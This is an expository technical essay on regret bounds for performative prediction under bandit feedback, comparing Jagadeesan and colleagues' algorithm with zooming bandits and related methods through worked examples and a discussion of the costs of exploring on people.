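The proof for the zooming algorithm relies on a symmetric distance. It shows that the algorithm activates only a few poor arms, because such arms must be far apart. When the algorithm activates an arm, the older arms do not cover it, so its distance from each of them is larger than that arm's confidence radius. With a symmetric distance, this separates the two arms regardless of which came first. With the asymmetric d, it gives a lower bound only on the distance from the older arm to the newer one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that the proof does not need the triangle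 inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but this does not remove the need for symmetry. The objection applies to the existing proof, and Jagadeesan and colleagues do not show that every version of zooming would fail.

The paper's algorithm avoids the problem by separating two tasks that zooming combines. It learns how the population responds by deploying models from a net whose spacing depends only on ordinary distance and L_zε. Within a phase, it picks models from the net at random, and it uses estimated risks only to decide which models to discard.

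## The regret bound, its assumptions and the cost of exploring on people

The survivors of each phase have nearly optimal risk. To turn this into a bound on total regret, we have to count how many rounds the learner spends on models of each quality. Jagadeesan and colleagues do this in their Theorem 3. After T rounds, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · ((L_zε)^d B²/m_0)^(1/(d+2)) + B√(T/m_0), with B = √(log T) + C.

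The zooming dimension d measures how many near-optimal models the learner has to tell apart, and C bounds the complexity of the losses. Without B and m_0, the bound is T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)) + √T, and L_θ does not appear in it.

The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1 and parameter vectors of length at most 1. The learner must know T, C and L_zε in advance. The number of samples per round, m_0, must be small compared with B², which holds for any fixed m_0 once T is large enough. The Wasserstein condition on the data can be replaced by the requirement that DPR(θ, θ') changes at a rate of at most L_zε as the deployed model θ changes.

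### Where the two terms come from

In a phase with tolerance γ, every model active at the start has a risk within 16γ of the minimum, because the previous phase had tolerance 2γ. The learner deploys each model it tries for about B²/(γ²m_0) rounds, which adds regret of order B²/(γm_0) per model. This regret doubles whenever the tolerance halves, so the latest phase dominates the total.

As long as γ is at least L_zε, the net needs only one model, and sampling error is the only difficulty. For any cut-off γ, the phases up to that point add about B²/(γm_0) to the regret, and the remaining rounds add at most about Tγ. The sum is smallest at γ = B/√(m_0T), where it is of order B√(T/m_0), which is the √T term in the bound.

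Once γ falls below L_zε, the learner also has to explore how the data respond to different models. It may have to deploy about (L_zε/γ)^d models in a phase, which multiplies the regret from that phase by the same factor. Balancing this larger regret against Tγ gives the term with T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

The same argument shows that, if T is large enough, the expected excess risk of the algorithm's last model is at most of the order of the exploration term divided by T.

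### Zooming dimension

The learner only has to cover the models that are still active, which may be a small part of the parameter space. A problem has α-zooming dimension d if the following holds for all 0 < r ≤ s ≤ 1. Whenever a set of models with excess risk of at most 16αs is covered with as few models as possible at spacing s, at most a constant times (3/s)^d of the covering models have excess risk between 16αr and 32αr. The value of α is L_zε for the performative algorithm and L_θ + L_zε for the bandit baseline.

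In the video example, the excess risk is 0.25(θ − 0.4)², so the models with excess risk of at most x lie within 2√x of 0.4. Since x is proportional to s, the width of this interval is proportional to √s. Covering it takes about √s/s = 1/√s models, so the zooming dimension is ½. Similarly, a bowl-shaped minimum in 16 parameters has a zooming dimension of 8. If the risk is flat around the optimum, the zooming dimension can be as high as the number of parameters.

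Potfer and Perchet (2026), in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit*, object that zooming dimension describes only how regret grows in the long run, not how large it will be over a given number of rounds. In the video example, for instance, the worst model is only 0.09 worse than the best, so every model counts as near-optimal, and the problem is effectively one-dimensional, until the spacing drops below 0.0225. The algorithm reaches that spacing in phase 8, when it needs more than 8 million visitors for each model it deploys.

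Theorem 3 uses a sequential version of the zooming dimension, which is never larger than the ordinary one. It accounts for how the first deployments of a phase can make later ones unnecessary. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example with three good models, whose risks are 0, 1/8 and 15/64, while all others have a risk of 1. If the learner deploys the model with risk 1/8 first, the lower bound on the risk of the third model is 7/32, which is above the cut-off of 3/16, so the learner never deploys it. If the order is random, the learner deploys at most 1.5 of the two suboptimal models on average. With the constant in the definition set to one, this reduces the dimension from at least 0.39 to at most 0.23.

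### How much better than a bandit

Under the same conditions, and with a finite L_θ, the zooming algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues has regret of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (log T/m_0)^(1/(d+2)) · (L_θ + L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

This is Proposition 1 of the paper, although a later passage calls it Proposition 4. The table compares the two bounds for a million rounds, with d = 8 and L_θ = 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms, m_0 and the complexity of the model class, so the numbers are not forecasts.

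| L_zε | Performative feedback: exploration + sampling error | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251,000 + 1,000 | 437,000 |
| 0.1 | 39,800 + 1,000 | 271,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,300 + 1,000 | 253,000 |
| 0 | 0 + 1,000 | 251,000 |

Performative feedback reduces the bound by a factor of about 35 when L_zε is 0.01, but by a factor of less than 2 when L_zε is 1. For a fixed ε above zero and a fixed d, both bounds have the same power of T, and performative feedback improves only the constant that multiplies it. With d = 8, ten times as many rounds eventually mean about eight times as much regret for either method. The improvement becomes large only as the response vanishes. In that limit, regret grows like √T, and the number of parameters matters only through C.

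The zooming dimension may also be smaller with performative feedback, because a smaller α means fewer models count as near-optimal. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider this likely. But reducing α by a fixed factor often reduces the number of these models by a fixed factor too, which changes only the constant, not the dimension. In the video example, the dimension is ½ for both methods.

A very rich model class can make the performative bound larger than the bandit bound, because the performative bound grows with C and the bandit bound does not contain it. With L_zε = 0.01 and one sample per round, this happens when C exceeds about 300, if we now include logarithms but still ignore constants. When L_θ is finite, C grows roughly like the square root of the number of parameters, so reaching 300 would take something like 100,000 parameters with a zooming dimension of still only 8. Jagadeesan and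 colleagues suggest combining the confidence bounds of both algorithms but leave this to future work.

The paper has no lower bound, so it does not show that regret must grow this fast. Potfer and Perchet cite matching upper and lower bounds of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithms, for the worst case in d dimensions, but these are for bandit feedback. Bandit bounds have also improved since 2008. Potfer and Perchet reduce the exponent to (d+1)/(d*+2) when the optimal options form a set whose dimension d* is larger than d. With d = 1 and d* = 2, for instance, the exponent falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

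The paper also has no experiments, only plots of invented risk curves.

### When the response is linear

So far the learner has known only how strongly the data can respond. It can do much better if it also knows the form of the response. In a location family, deploying θ adds the same shift to every data point:

z = z_0 + μᵀθ,

where z_0 comes from a fixed base distribution and μ is an unknown matrix. This can happen when applicants try to improve their scores. If the score is linear in their features and the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change, all applicants shift their features by the same amount.

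Jagadeesan and colleagues' Algorithm 2 learns the matrix μ while it deploys models. In each round it fits μ to all past data by least squares and finds which matrices remain plausible given the sampling error. It then calculates the lowest risk each model could have under any plausible matrix, and deploys the model with the lowest value. If that model's risk turns out to be higher than this value, the new data help to rule out the matrix that gave the low estimate. The method adapts LinUCB, a standard algorithm for bandits with linear rewards. The performative risk needn't be linear, because the algorithm only uses the linearity of the shift and can calculate the rest from the known loss.

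Its regret is of order

√T · max(d_Θ, √(d_Θ m)) · max(L_z, 1)/√m_0,

up to logarithms, where d_Θ is the number of parameters and m is the dimension of a data point. The loss can again depend on θ in any way. The analysis assumes that the learner knows the base distribution, for example from data that predate any model, though Jagadeesan and colleagues say that a finite sample from it would also do.

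The improvement is large for long horizons, but there may be none for shorter ones. With eight parameters, eight-dimensional data, L_z = 1 and one sample per round, the bound is about 8,000 after a million rounds, no better than the 7,300 in the table for L_zε = 0.01. After 100 million rounds, it is about 80,000, compared with about 408,000 for the general bound.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic studied location families in 2021. Their method estimates the shift, then minimizes the estimated risk offline. It achieves a similar rate, √T(d_Θ + m), but requires the performative risk to be strongly convex. However, it does not assume that the learner knows the base distribution, so the two results are not directly comparable.

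Both methods depend on the response being linear. Lin and Zrnic's *Plug-in Performative Optimization* examines what happens when it isn't. As Kehrenberg and colleagues summarize it, the learner deploys a range of models, uses the data to fit a simple model of the response, and minimizes the risk that the fitted model predicts. More data reduce the prediction's statistical error but not its misspecification error. Lin and Zrnic argue that the gain in efficiency can still be worth that remaining error.

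To see why, suppose the share of visitors who play the video is 0.2 + 0.25√θ. A platform that fits a straight line through the shares at θ = 0 and θ = 1 gets 0.2 + 0.25θ, so it deploys θ = 0.4. Its estimate of the risk is off by up to 0.026, but the model it chooses is only 0.001 worse than the true optimum, θ = 0.452. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee here, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero and so no finite ε exists. The 0.001 gap never closes, though, and it adds about 10 to the regret every 10,000 rounds.

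### Counting people instead of rounds

In *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to Theorem 3. They argue that regret should count the people subject to imperfect models, not rounds. They also point out that the theorem's bound depends exponentially on the zooming dimension, while their own is linear in the number of parameters.

The choice between people and rounds makes little difference when each round has the same number of people. If N = m_0T people encounter the models, the regret summed over people is m_0 times the regret summed over rounds. Multiplying the bound in Theorem 3 by m_0 gives

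N^((d+1)/(d+2)) · ((L_zε)^d B²)^(1/(d+2)) + B√N.

m_0 has cancelled out, so Theorem 3 already provides a bound per person, and one that doesn't depend on how many people each round includes. The distinction matters for algorithms that collect different numbers of samples at different steps, as the one by Chen and colleagues does.

The objection about dimension is correct, but how much it matters depends on the accuracy the learner wants. To bring the average excess risk down to δ, the exploration term requires about (L_zε/δ)^d/δ² rounds. This grows exponentially with d only if δ is smaller than L_zε. With d = 8 and L_zε = 0.01, an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, whereas an accuracy of 0.001 takes 10^14. (The true numbers could be far larger, since any constant in the regret bound enters here to the tenth power.)

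Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by assuming more. They describe the data distribution by a parameter vector φ, such as the share of plays in the video example, and assume that the learner knows the distribution's form but not how φ depends on θ. The performative risk must be convex in φ, though it may be nonconvex in θ. Their algorithm has an outer loop, which searches for the best φ, and an inner loop, which deploys models until one produces the target φ. The inner loop also requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current distribution is from the target, to be convex in θ. An extra loss of 0.1 for forecasts between 0.2 and 0.3 would violate convexity in φ, because the risk would then jump as the share of plays changes, but Theorem 3 would still apply.

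Under these assumptions, their regret is of order

(d_Θ + d_Φ) · N_KL^(1/6) · N^(5/6),

where d_Φ is the number of entries in φ and N_KL is the number of samples needed for each estimate of the divergence. The algorithm has to estimate the divergence more accurately as N grows, so N_KL increases too. If halving the error takes four times as many samples, the overall exponent rises from 5/6 to 13/14.

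Even if we treat N_KL as 1, Chen and colleagues' linear dependence gives a smaller bound only at enormous scales in the example above. With d_Θ = d_Φ = 8 and a million people, their bound is 1.6 million, which is more than the maximum possible loss. The bound in Theorem 3 is about 7,300 for L_zε = 0.01, and it stays smaller than theirs until N reaches about 10^42. For L_zε = 1, the crossover is at about 10^18. These figures ignore constants, and many more parameters would favor Chen and colleagues' bound, but their objection has little practical force for moderate dimensions.

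### What the regret leaves out

Jagadeesan and colleagues treat social welfare as an important limitation, because every deployment affects people. They see it as an advantage that their algorithm can rule out bad models without deploying them, but they also consider safety limits on exploration crucial in practice, and their algorithm has none. The theorem bounds only the total regret, which still allows a few very harmful deployments early on, when the learner knows least.

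Low regret may also be compatible with serious harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the loss measures only accuracy, this forecast gets a low loss because it was correct. Limiting the loss would not prevent such cases, so a safety rule would have to limit harm to patients directly.

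Regret also leaves out the cost of changing models. Testing and releasing a new model may cost a firm much more than collecting another week of data under its current one, but the definition counts each as one round. The performative confidence bounds algorithm keeps each model in place for many rounds, which limits this cost. In the video example, it needs at most ten deployments to complete phases 0 to 5, during which about 600,000 visitors see the page. Algorithm 2, by contrast, may switch to a different model every round.

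The hardest requirement to meet is knowing L_zε. The learner can often work out L_z from the loss, but ε depends on people's behavior, and Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally unknown. Overestimating ε is safe, but with d = 8, a value ten times too high makes the exploration term about six times larger. Underestimating it can be worse. Suppose the video platform assumes that ε is 0.025, a tenth of its true value, and deploys θ = 0. Even if it knew the resulting data distribution exactly, its bounds would rule out every model above 0.37, including the optimum at 0.4. The algorithm never reinstates a discarded model, so the platform would keep incurring regret forever. Bandit researchers have developed methods for an unknown rate of change, and Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest adapting them.

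There is little field evidence to help choose a value for ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Doing so could be very expensive or even unethical, and it would reveal the response only to the models that were tried. Most experiments in this area instead add an artificial response to an existing dataset. The researchers choose the strength of that response, so a bank or a hospital can't use their results to learn ε for its own customers or patients.
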